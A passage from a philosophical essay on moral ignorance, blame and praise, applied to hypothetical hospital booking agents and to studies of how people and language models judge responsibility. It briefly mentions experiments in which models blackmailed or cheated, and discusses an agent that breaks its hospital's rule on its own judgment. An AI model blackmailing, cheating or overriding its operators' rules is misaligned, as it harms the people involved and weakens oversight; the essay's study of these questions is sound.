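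These admissions affect who could plead ignorance. A model that has learned from its training that moral knowledge is incomplete knows in general that its beliefs need scrutiny, which is all the awareness FitzPatrick requires. It couldn't claim, as the lord could, that it had never occurred to anyone to doubt. Guerrero's principle about acting despite doubt is harder to apply, because a general suspicion that some of one's beliefs are wrong doesn't identify any particular act to avoid. Anthropic, as the developer, likewise can't be expected to remove an error that nobody can identify. But having said that there are probably some errors, it would have a poor excuse for making its models hard to correct or for ignoring critics who pointed one out.

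### The training behind case B

The agent in case B learned from old records to give certain patients little weight. This could have happened in several quite different ways, and the hospital would need to find out which.

The first question is what the agent had learned before it saw the records. A small program trained on nothing else was as isolated as a system can be, but it probably has no moral concepts and is exempt from responsibility. If its developers built the agent on a current language model, the model's training text contained many objections to treating patients unequally. If the agent says in an ordinary conversation that a patient's background shouldn't affect his chance of getting to dialysis, but its cancellations still depend on background, it has the principle and doesn't apply it. The excuse that the records taught it nothing better then fails, though volitionists who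 require a conscious judgment would still excuse it.

The hospital should also check the records for objections. Nurses may have written beside some of the old cancellations that the patient needed his treatment. If the engineers left these notes in, the agent had access to the evidence. If they deleted the notes as clutter, or penalised the agent for restoring a ride after a complaint, they caused its ignorance, and most of the blame moves to them. Engineers who deleted the notes could hardly claim not to know about the objections, since they had read them.

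The date of the records matters as well. If they come from a time when nobody at the hospital saw anything wrong in the practice, the clerks of that time may have had the lord's excuse. That excuse doesn't extend to the agent or the engineers, who are working now, when people know better. Later corrections can also affect who is to blame. If the hospital corrects the weighting in March and an April update restores the old weighting from the same files, the agent is no more to blame than it was at first, but the engineers can no longer say that they didn't know what was in the files.

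Attributionists will think much of this is irrelevant. If a patient misses dialysis because an agent gives his health too little weight, he has the same complaint against the agent whether its ignorance was isolated, correctable or imposed.

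## Praise for doing right while believing it wrong

Some people who have learned a bad morality behave better than it requires. In Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up among people who assume that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. He looks for an excuse, finds none, and resolves to turn Jim in. When the chance comes, he can't do it. He calls himself weak and decides that being good is so hard he may as well stay bad.

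Philosophers call this *inverse akrasia* because Huck acts rightly against a mistaken judgment, whereas in ordinary akrasia a person usually acts wrongly against a correct one. His ignorance is moral, like that of the ancient slave-owning lord whom Rosen excuses. Philosophers disagree about whether the lord's false belief removes the blame for keeping slaves, and also about whether Huck's removes the praise for helping Jim.

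### The reasons that make an act right

The praise in dispute is moral worth, the credit an agent earns for a right act because of why she did it. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) compares two people who give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other on her accountant's advice. Their acts are equally good, but only the first person deserves much credit.

Kant's grocer charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He earns no credit for this because his reason has nothing to do with what makes the prices fair. Arpaly shows that the explanation can't be that pursuing profit is an unreliable way of doing right. Even in a world where some invisible hand ensured that it always led people to do right, the grocer would be no more admirable.

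Arpaly holds that an agent deserves praise for a right act if she did it for the reasons that make it right, and more praise the deeper the concern that led her to do it. That concern must be for what really matters morally, whatever she believes about morality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arpaly's 2003 book *Unprincipled Virtue* requires that the agent want, for its own sake, to do things that have right-making features, whether or not she would describe them that way.

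On Arpaly's reading of *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim for the right reasons. On the raft he constantly notices, without ever reflecting on it, that Jim is a person much like himself, who shares his language and superstitions. He even finds himself apologizing to Jim, which would be unthinkable if he really saw him as property. He can't turn Jim in largely because he has come to see him as a person, and that is a reason why helping him is right, though Huck doesn't know that it is his reason.

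Other readings give Huck less credit. Jonathan Bennett (1974) saw him as a soft-hearted boy who couldn't bear to see a man in chains. Arpaly agrees that Huck would deserve no praise if he had acted from some primitive mechanism, like people's tendency to favor animals with big eyes, because he wouldn't have been acting for a reason. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* (2024) argues that Huck was morally incapable of betraying Jim. It also discusses Neoptolemus, who in a play by Sophocles agrees to cheat a sick man and then can't go through with it. Aristotle thought Neoptolemus praiseworthy for abandoning his decision, since it pained him to lie (1146a18–21). Incapacity need not count against either of them. If Huck can't betray Jim because he cares so much about him, that is a reason to praise Huck.

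Praise also depends on how much the person cares. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, recorded attacks of compassion for the regime's victims, which he called weakness of will and blamed on stress and fatigue. Arpaly imagines that one evening he is too tired to resist and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany. Even if he acts for the same reasons as Huck, his compassion is shallow, because he usually overcomes it easily. Huck doesn't need to be tired to help Jim. Arpaly treats such facts as evidence of how much someone cares, because the more a person cares about something, the more it takes to stop them from acting for its sake.

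### Rival verdicts on Huck, Ron and Göbbels

Arpaly also describes Huck's opposite, Ron, who believes that killing is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He would very much like to kill Tamara, and refrains only because she is Jewish and he wants to do right. He does the right thing and correctly believes that he is doing it, but Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why it would be wrong to kill her.

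Four other philosophers offer different conditions for praise or blame. Julia Markovits holds that an act has moral worth if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right, which is the first half of Arpaly's account. Paulina Sliwa thinks we praise people only for doing the right thing intentionally, which takes know-how and knowledge of what is right. Zoë Johnson King, who wrote *Accidentally Doing the Right Thing*, defends the view that an act gets its worth from the agent's concern to do right. Michael Zimmerman thinks that what counts is whether a person believes she is doing wrong.

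| | Huck | Ron | Göbbels on his tired evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arpaly | Praise | No praise | Hardly any praise |
| Markovits | Praise | No praise | Praise |
| Sliwa | No praise | No praise, since he is right only by luck | No praise |
| Johnson King | No praise | Praise, unless his true belief must be more than luck | No praise |
| Zimmerman | Blame | Praise, if belief settles praise as it settles blame | Blame |

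On Markovits's condition alone, Göbbels deserves as much credit as Huck. Arpaly's second condition avoids this result, though a defender of Markovits could say that the two acts are equally creditable but Göbbels is a much worse man.

Sliwa's argument is plausible for many skills. Someone who types random characters and happens to enter the right password hasn't logged in intentionally. But Huck knows how to protect Jim and means to do it. Arpaly can accept that Huck doesn't intentionally do *the right thing*, under that description, and say that we praise him for intentionally helping Jim. If blame required moral knowledge too, moral ignorance would excuse most of the people whom volitionists excuse. That goes further than Sliwa's later suggestion that moral ignorance may only lessen blame.

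Johnson King's charge that such people do right by accident is harder to answer, because Huck cannot check whether his feelings are leading him well. If he felt the same loyalty to a murderer, he might protect him too. Arpaly answers that reliability is the wrong test, as the grocer shows, and that credit depends on the connection between the content of a person's motive and what makes the act right. If Huck would protect any friend, whatever the friend had done, we should conclude that loyalty moved him more than Jim's humanity did, and give him less credit.

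An example in Arpaly's later paper *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways* is a problem for Zimmerman's view. Ted thinks he is "not a moral guy" because he drinks, gambles and doesn't mind that his brother is gay. But he cares about people not being miserable. When his friend Clarissa has a crisis, he buys her a drink, correctly judging that it will help her to talk, although he believes that buying it is wrong. If he believes it is wrong all things considered, Zimmerman's reasoning implies that he is blameworthy for this kindness. Zimmerman would say that Ted has defied what he takes to be the demands of morality. Defying them would be a fault in someone who did it for its own sake, but Ted does it to help Clarissa.

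### How praise depends on blame

The same paper argues that what we think about blame limits what we can think about praise. Some philosophers want to give credit both for the wish to do right and for concern about the features that make acts right. Arpaly argues that this combination is impossible:

1. A motive that gives right acts moral worth never leads to a blameworthy act, unless something like self-deception is also at work. Someone who acts wrongly out of pure good will has an excuse, because at least she tried.
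2. The wish to do right sometimes leads people with honest but false moral beliefs to do wrong.
3. So if the wish to do right gives acts moral worth, an honest belief that one's act is right excuses it.
4. If believing that an act is right removes blame, believing that an act is wrong removes praise.
5. So if the wish to do right gives acts moral worth, Huck deserves no praise.
6. But if concern for the features that make acts right gives them moral worth, Huck does deserve praise.

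The fourth step relies on a comparison with factual ignorance. If Eve gives Sasha poison, believing it is vitamins, she is not to blame. If she gives him vitamins, believing they are poison, she deserves no praise, even if she only wanted to watch him swallow a purple pill. Since Rosen claims that moral ignorance excuses just as factual ignorance does, Arpaly concludes that moral ignorance should likewise rule out praise.

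If so, it is inconsistent to excuse the agent in case B because it honestly believes that the cancellation is permissible and also praise the agent in case C, which believes that its warning is wrong.

The fourth step is the weak point, because Rosen excuses the lord partly because we can't reasonably demand that he see what only a moral genius could see. That is an argument about fairness, and praising Huck doesn't seem unfair to him. Rosen could therefore excuse the lord and praise Huck. Arpaly says in a note that such differences between praise and blame, even if they are real, would not matter to the argument, but she doesn't explain why. They seem to matter a good deal to anyone who bases the ignorance excuse on fairness.

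### What inverse akrasia would be in a machine

In case C, the booking agent warns a patient about his cancelled ride to keep him from harm, although it judges the warning wrong. For this to be inverse akrasia, the judgment must be the agent's own, and the agent must act against it in response to what makes the warning right.

A line in the agent's instructions isn't enough to give it a moral judgment. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* takes moral judgments to be about what is right or good in a non-reductive sense, and describes them as the point where thought becomes practical. An agent that merely records "hospital policy forbids this" has a belief about the hospital. Huck also got his principle from other people, but he made it his own, since he reproaches himself for breaking it. The agent's judgment would look like its own if it condemned other agents for giving such warnings,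 defended the rule when somebody questioned it, and kept applying it after the hospital deleted it from the instructions.

The judgment should also have some influence on what the agent does. Suppose developers run the agent 100 times on each of three patients. It tells the patient about a cancellation in 2 runs when the cancellation does him no harm, in 15 when he would miss a routine check-up, and in 95 when he would miss dialysis. This would suggest that the rule restrains the agent and that the prospect of harm overcomes it. If a copy of the agent, asked just before each warning, replied that it ought to keep quiet, the agent would have acted against its own judgment.

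Such an agent need not show any sign of struggle. Ted, for example, buys the drink without agonizing. Arpaly points out that many people feel little inner conflict when they fail to live by their principles, and mentions the slang term "Jack Mormon" for someone who accepts the church's teachings but doesn't follow them.

Several other things could produce the same warning:

- *A malfunction.* Perhaps a faulty template sends a message whenever anyone cancels a ride. The agent would then warn patients however little they stood to lose. A warning that appears in a few runs through random sampling, equally often at every level of harm, would be no more creditable.
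- *A second rule.* The hospital may also have told the agent to prevent harm to patients, and the agent may rank that rule higher. It would then be doing what it thinks it ought to do. Its credit would depend on why it follows the second rule. Arpaly imagines Steve, a teacher who has not missed a class in 26 years, but whose attendance comes from a blind work ethic that he would show just as well managing children in an unsafe fireworks factory. Developers could replace the second rule with a harmful one and see whether the agent obeys it just as faithfully.
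- *A change of mind.* The agent may have thought about the patient and concluded that the rule has exceptions. Sliwa could then praise it, since it would know that warning him was right. The sign of this would be that its verdict changed before it sent the message. Huck never revises his view that helping Jim is wrong.

The agent's concern about harm might also be shallow. If it warns patients whose records contain the word "dialysis" but not those whose records describe the same treatment in other words, its behavior is like the reflex that makes people favor big-eyed animals. If it warns a patient only after hundreds of messages have pushed the rule out of its working memory, it is more like Göbbels on his tired evening than like Huck. Developers could measure the depth of its concern by repeating the rule more and more forcefully and seeing when the warnings stop.

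If the agent passes these tests and has beliefs and concerns at all, philosophers would judge it as they judge Huck. Arpaly and Markovits would praise it, Sliwa and Johnson King wouldn't, and Zimmerman would blame it. Many philosophers who praise Huck say that his act reveals who he really is. That explanation would be awkward for a language model, which can play many characters. But *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* concludes that those who base responsibility on quality of will should stop talking about real selves. If that is right, we only need to know whether concern about harm to the patient produced the warning, not which of the model's characters is the real one.

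Someone can praise the agent for the warning and still want it to change its principles. Arpaly thinks Huck would be a better person without his appalling convictions, and that some good acts, such as voting well, are very hard to do without sound principles. The agent in case C would presumably tell other agents to keep patients uninformed if the hospital asked it to write guidance for them.

To tell the two kinds of motive apart, Arpaly imagines a clever teacher who convinces two good people that morality requires something wrong. Diana, who cares about doing whatever morality requires, starts doing it. Deirdre, who cares about the people affected, refuses, and might say that if refusing is wrong, she doesn't want to be right. This is hard to try on people, but developers could give an AI agent a persuasive argument for a bad rule and watch what it does. They might not want every agent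 to be like Deirdre, because an agent that ignores its stated principles when it cares about something else is hard to predict and might care about something bad.

### Conduct better than principles

Anthropic's blackmail experiments and METR's work on cheating, both from 2025, produced evidence about models that act worse than they judge they should. Neither provides a clear case of a model that acts better than it judges it should, and neither do the hacking incidents that Anthropic reported in 2026. The internal research model that stopped when it realized its target was real had changed its mind about a fact, and its action then matched its judgment.

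A clear case would require a model with a mistaken moral view, and most developers try to remove such views, so historical models would be natural subjects. Talkie-1930, for example, disapproves of marriage between people of different races. Researchers could ask it to help specific interracial couples find a home or settle a quarrel with their parents. If it still disapproved in general but helped these couples as carefully as any others, its conduct would be better than its principles. It would still be unclear whether it cared about the couples or was only imitating the kindly tone of an old advice column.

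### The objection that machines cannot act for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines can't act for the right reasons, which would leave nothing to praise in case C. They were writing about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Madock (2024) sets out their two arguments in *Robot warfare*.

The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a list of rules, and that machines can only follow rules. This fits a program whose engineers wrote out its principles one by one. A trained model's code specifies how to calculate with numbers that the model learned from examples, and nobody wrote those numbers as moral rules. That moral rules are hard to list doesn't show that a system couldn't learn to judge cases without a list.

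Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's second argument applies even if a machine might decide as well as a person. They imagine a racist soldier who fights in a just war and obeys all its rules, but kills because he hates the enemy. Most people find it objectionable to send him. They then imagine a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by killing, and they think sending him is objectionable too. An autonomous weapon resembles the second soldier because, on their view, it acts for no reasons. They regard this as a strong moral reason against using such weapons, though other considerations could outweigh it.

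The argument depends on what it takes to act for a reason. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser draw on accounts that require something like a belief that a consideration counts in favor of the act, and they deny that machines can have such attitudes. On Arpaly's account, Huck doesn't believe that Jim's humanity counts in favor of helping him, since he thinks everything decisive counts against it. He still acts for a moral reason, because Jim's humanity moves him to help. If Arpaly is right, a machine's lack of moral beliefs doesn't show that it can't act for the right reasons.

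Arpaly's account doesn't show that any machine deserves such praise. It requires concern, which Arpaly treats as a kind of desire, and the theories of desire that Altehenger and colleagues applied to a self-driving taxi set different requirements for having one. Semler denies that existing systems have mental states or respond to moral reasons. She concludes that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to them, even if the results are reliable, because this replaces moral actions with mere behavior.

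Critics have raised other objections to the weapons argument. Madock imagines an ideal war in which machines fight only machines, no civilians are in the area, and nobody dies. Such a war seems permissible even though the machines act for no reasons, so their lack of reasons can't be what makes autonomous weapons wrong. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a good answer, since they object to machines making decisions over life and death, and no human life is at stake in Madock's war. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also thinks there is very good reason to consider their argument unsound.

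*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) compares the machines with real soldiers, who don't always act for the right reasons. It argues that weapons incapable of acting for the wrong reason are preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. This may be true of a weapon that has no reasons, but it is more doubtful for systems that learn from human records. The agent in case B doesn't hate anyone, but it gives some patients less weight than others. A machine that can respond to the right features can presumably respond to the wrong ones too.

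### Credit for what training produced

If the agent in case C does act because the patient would be harmed, its developers may have trained it to. Arpaly's account doesn't hold this against it. Huck and Oskar Schindler, the businessman who saved Jews from the Nazis, deserve praise because they respond to moral reasons, not because they trained themselves to care. The concern can also be new. Arpaly imagines a teacher who is indifferent to his students until he reads a novel about teaching and comes to care about them deeply. We might wait to see whether the change lasts, but if his concern really is deep, we have no reason to value it less than a colleague's lifelong devotion.

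On this account, whether a model deserves credit depends on which concern its training produced. Developers often reward a model for answers that people approve of, and it may learn to seek approval instead of caring about the patients. If approval always went with right conduct, such a model would be perfectly reliable but would deserve no credit, like the grocer in the world with the invisible hand. Case C is better evidence of concern for the patients than everyday good behavior is, because the agent gives the warning even though the rule forbids it. But the agent may have learned that people like kindness more than obedience, so developers would also need cases in which the people judging it would prefer that it stay silent.

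Those who think a person's history matters will give less credit. If the agent in case B escapes blame because it had no part in choosing the records it learned from, it seems the agent in case C should lose credit because it had no part in acquiring its concern. But Susan Wolf argued in 1980 that a person who can't help doing right, because she sees the reasons for it so clearly, still deserves praise, whereas a person who can't help doing wrong doesn't deserve blame. On that view, good training could leave an agent's credit intact, although bad training would excuse an agent's wrongdoing.

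Developers who taught the agent to care about patients deserve some credit for the warning, as parents do for raising a kind child, and this doesn't reduce the agent's own credit. A developer deserves no credit for writing the rule against warning patients, even if the same developer also taught the agent to care.

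## How people and language models apply the ignorance excuse

Philosophers who argue about ignorance rely on examples, and an example works only if readers react as the writer expects. Survey participants, for instance, did not seem to share Wolf's reaction to JoJo, the dictator's son. Psychologists test such reactions by giving many people the same story, changing one detail and comparing the answers. Some researchers now give language models the same kind of story.

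### A robot that pollutes the groundwater

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, compared judgments about machines, people and companies. They recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the 513 who answered carefully enough. Each participant read one version of a story about a farming company. Jarvis manages the potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is either an employee, a subcontracting firm or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, who can take his own decisions", and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either a dry season follows and many people fall ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertilizer and nobody does.

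Jarvis's knowledge had by far the largest effect on participants' judgments. On average, they rated the act's wrongness above the midpoint of a seven-point scale when Jarvis knew and below it when Jarvis didn't, whether Jarvis was an employee, a firm or a robot. Jarvis's knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, compared with about 4% for the kind of agent.

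Participants seem to have excused the robot, since they blamed it when it knew and much less when it didn't. If they had thought of it as exempt, like a thermostat, they would have given it little blame in either version. But the story calls the robot "he" and says that he makes his own decisions, which assumes much of what philosophers dispute. Stuart and Kneer acknowledge that participants may have imagined a futuristic, human-like machine. The story also doesn't mention whether the robot thought it wrong to pollute the water. Participants who blamed the knowing robot may have assumed that it did, so we can't infer from their answers what they would say about case B.

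People may use "know" loosely when they talk about machines. To test this, Stuart and Kneer asked participants how far they agreed that Jarvis knew, "knew" (in quotation marks), had information or was aware that the groundwater would be polluted. If participants had been speaking loosely, they should have preferred the more cautious wordings for the robot, but they showed no significant preference for them. The story had already told participants outright whether Jarvis knew, which weakens this evidence.

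One result went the other way. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the firm. They even blamed the knowing robot less than they did when rain had prevented the harm, and were somewhat less inclined to agree that it had known. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that once there are victims, people look for a human who is really responsible. If so, the wish to blame somebody else sometimes leads people to conclude that the machine didn't really know, and its supposed ignorance is not their reason for excusing it. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from a single story and the drop in the robot's blame was barely significant when it knew (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't.

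### A driver with a warning

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, studied a much simpler machine. Their 746 participants read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, where an approaching car has right of way. The driver's car has an AI assistant that gives warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant is either on or off, and the driver either crashes or doesn't. Participants rated the responsibility of the driver and the assistant from −100 to 100.

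Participants gave the assistant much more credit when the driver avoided a crash than blame when there was one. After a crash, they rated its responsibility 47 points higher if it had been on than if it had been off. When the driver avoided a crash, the difference was 137 points, and they rated the assistant about as responsible as the driver.

The driver's own rating bears more directly on the knowledge requirement, because a working assistant gives him more information. Participants held him less responsible than a driver without an assistant, by 28 points after a crash and by 43 when he avoided one. Longin and colleagues considered that the extra information might lead people to hold him more responsible. Participants seem to have treated the assistant as sharing in the act, not merely informing the driver, although most also agreed that it was a tool.

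In a second study, 194 people read the crash story with an ordinary warning system in place of the AI. Longin and colleagues conclude that people divide responsibility only when AI is involved. The ratings of the device fit this conclusion. Participants rated the ordinary system more than 100 points below the driver whether it was on or off, while the gap for a working AI assistant was 68 points. The driver's ratings fit less well, because his rating still fell by 17 points when the ordinary system was on, although this drop was not statistically significant.

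Neither study varied what the assistant knew. An assistant that is switched off detects nothing, but it also does nothing, so its low rating doesn't show that people excuse it for ignorance.

### Forgetting the cake

Capacitarians blame forgetful people if they could have remembered, and Angela Smith blames them if they didn't care enough. *Responsibility for forgetting* (Murray, Murray and colleagues, 2019) tested these two views against each other in three online experiments with 281, 399 and 387 participants. In the first two, Randy promises his wife that he will buy ingredients for a friend's birthday cake, gets a phone call about his job, and drives past the shop. In the third, he forgets to submit a form for a work trip. The stories varied how much Randy cared about the task and how stressful the call was. Before he forgets the form, for example, he learns either that his father is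 in hospital with severe chest pain or that his brother can't come to a football match.

Stress accounted for about 5%, 15% and 36% of the otherwise unexplained variation in blame in the three experiments. Concern accounted for about 3% in each of the first two and 0.3% in the third, where its effect was not significant. Participants still thought Randy was somewhat responsible when he was under great stress, so stress was a partial excuse.

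The abstract of the published paper says that concern doesn't affect judgments of responsibility at all, which is a stronger claim than these data support. When Randy cared less, participants blamed him slightly more in the first two experiments and thought he should feel guiltier in the third. Smith would expect a larger effect in this direction. Murray and colleagues instead take the rival theory to predict that people will hold Randy *less* responsible when he doesn't care, and their results are stronger evidence against that prediction than against Smith's.

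Participants may also have excused Randy because he was right to be thinking about his father, who might be dying, and not only because the stressful calls made it harder to remember the form. Murray and colleagues consider a similar objection and reply that if people were judging Randy's concerns, the stories' direct statements about how much he cared should have made more difference. The reply is fair but not decisive, because we learn more about a man from his worry about his father than from his interest in a conference.

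In seven experiments with 6,181 participants, Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026, *Forgetting and blame*) found that people usually judged someone more blameworthy if he said he failed because he forgot, apparently because they thought he could and should have prevented the forgetting. The excuse reduced blame when the forgetting seemed harder to prevent, because he had tried to remember or had a cognitive impairment. These judgments are close to Rudy's capacitarian account and far from volitionism.

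If people judge machines in the same way, "the system overlooked it" would be a weak excuse for the agent in case A, which could have found the patient's schedule with a one-second search.

### Language models as judges

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked 12 language models from families including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama to judge other people's ignorance. They ran seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, which made 19 configurations. Each configuration answered every version of the questions in ten separate sessions. They compared the answers with those people gave in a 2024 study by Chan and others.

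Two patients need a kidney, and there is only one. They are alike except that patient B drank heavily, took drugs or smoked, which can lead to kidney failure. He has since stopped, and his prospects are as good as patient A's. In one version he knew of the risk. In another he didn't know but could easily have found out, and most people around him knew. In a third he didn't know and couldn't easily have found out, and most people around him didn't know either. The models and the human participants then rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

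| Statement | Models, if he knew | Models, if he couldn't easily find out | Largest difference among people across the three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was responsible for the drinking, drug use or smoking | 6.38 | 3.87 | 0.03 |
| He was responsible for his kidney failure | 5.07 | 2.08 | 0.41 |
| If he loses the kidney because of his behaviour, it is his own fault | 3.82 | 1.45 | 0.61 |
| It would be unfair to decide on the basis of his behaviour | 5.30 | 6.21 | 0.14 |

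The models' ratings moved by up to three points, while people's ratings hardly moved. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the models apply the principle of informed consent from medical ethics more strictly than people do.

The models drew little distinction between a patient who knew and one who could easily have found out. A capacitarian would roughly agree, whereas a volitionist would excuse the second patient unless he had knowingly avoided the information. In other versions, where someone had told the patient there was no risk, the models treated him almost as leniently as the patient who had no way to find out. It made little difference whether a person or an AI agent had misled him. Peels likewise treats disbelieving ignorance and deep ignorance alike.

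The models seem to apply the excuse too broadly to the first statement. Not knowing that smoking harms the kidneys may excuse a man for his kidney failure, but he still chose to smoke. The people's steady ratings make more sense, unless the models took "responsible" to mean "blameworthy".

Participants in the fertilizer study gave great weight to what Jarvis knew, so it is harder to explain why people didn't excuse the ignorant patient for his kidney failure. One likely reason is that everybody knows heavy drinking and smoking are bad for you. The patient was unaware of one particular harm, whereas Jarvis was unaware of the only thing wrong with the fertilizer. The patient may therefore have foreseen enough to be responsible by Fischer and Tognazzini's loose standard of foresight. He also harmed himself, so these judgments may not apply to wrongs against others, like the cancelled ride.

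Hosseini and colleagues also asked who should get the kidney. Among the people, 67.6% gave it to patient A, 3.2% gave it to patient B, and the rest chose to decide at random. The models chose to decide at random in 82.6% of trials. Patient B's knowledge also affected the models' choices. They gave the kidney to patient A in 24.2% of trials when B had known of the risk and in 7.5% when he couldn't easily have found out.

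So models often held the patient responsible but declined to count it against him. Hosseini and colleagues examined 279 such trials from five configurations, and in 97% of them the written reasoning acknowledged his responsibility and then appealed to fairness. They sorted the reasoning by keywords, a coarse method, and a model's written reasons may not be what produced its decision. But the position is coherent, since someone can think a smoker is to blame for his illness without thinking that a doctor should withhold a kidney from him. Watson similarly separates judging a person from making him suffer for it.

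Some models differed from the average. Llama 4 Scout nearly always chose patient A, and GPT-5.4 mini chose patient B about a fifth of the time. Most models gave nearly the same answer in all ten sessions, so ten sessions with one model are not much like ten people. When the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, the share of random decisions fell from 83% to 64%, but the models remained far more sensitive than people to what the patient could have known.

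### From judgments to desert

Philosophers who support a theory by appealing to ordinary practice have to take such results seriously. If they say that we blame forgetful people for not caring, but we mostly blame them for lapses they could have prevented, they have described the practice wrongly. The results are less of a problem for Zimmerman, who can accept that most people blame the forgetful and argue that they are wrong to do so.

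Stuart and Kneer grant that people may be wrong to blame machines, but add that if the habit spreads, it will eventually acquire moral and legal significance. That is probably true, and manufacturers would be foolish to ignore it. But a practice can have legal force and still be a mistake. European courts once tried pigs for killing children, and few people now think the pigs were guilty.

The driving study gives a more specific reason for caution. Its participants assigned responsibility to the AI assistant but also called it a tool, and people don't ordinarily hold tools responsible. Perhaps they meant only that it helped cause the outcome, but their ratings of blame and praise followed the same pattern. We can't find out which of the two judgments is mistaken by counting how many people made both.

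A language model's skill in judging patients is also poor evidence that the model could itself deserve blame. In the kidney study, the prompt includes what the patient knew, and the model only has to connect that information with a verdict. To meet the knowledge requirement, a model would need to have information about its own act available when it acts. Even people can be good at judging what others knew and still miss facts about their own acts. A magistrate who is expert at telling careless drivers from unlucky ones can still drive through a red light while distracted. Similarly, a booking agent might give a sensible verdict on a clerk who relied on a false discharge record and then rely on one itself an hour later.

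The skill is better evidence on whether a model is exempt, because a system that distinguishes a patient who could have found out from one who couldn't is responding to something that matters morally, though it may only be repeating claims about informed consent from its training text. Developers could learn more by showing the booking agent the log of its own cancellation, first as the work of an unnamed clerk and then as its own. If it blamed the clerk for not checking the record but excused itself for the same omission, it would be applying the excuse as Mr. Potter applies his rules of evidence, strictly to other people and loosely to himself. If it blamed both equally but kept cancelling rides without checking, its verdicts would not be affecting its behavior.
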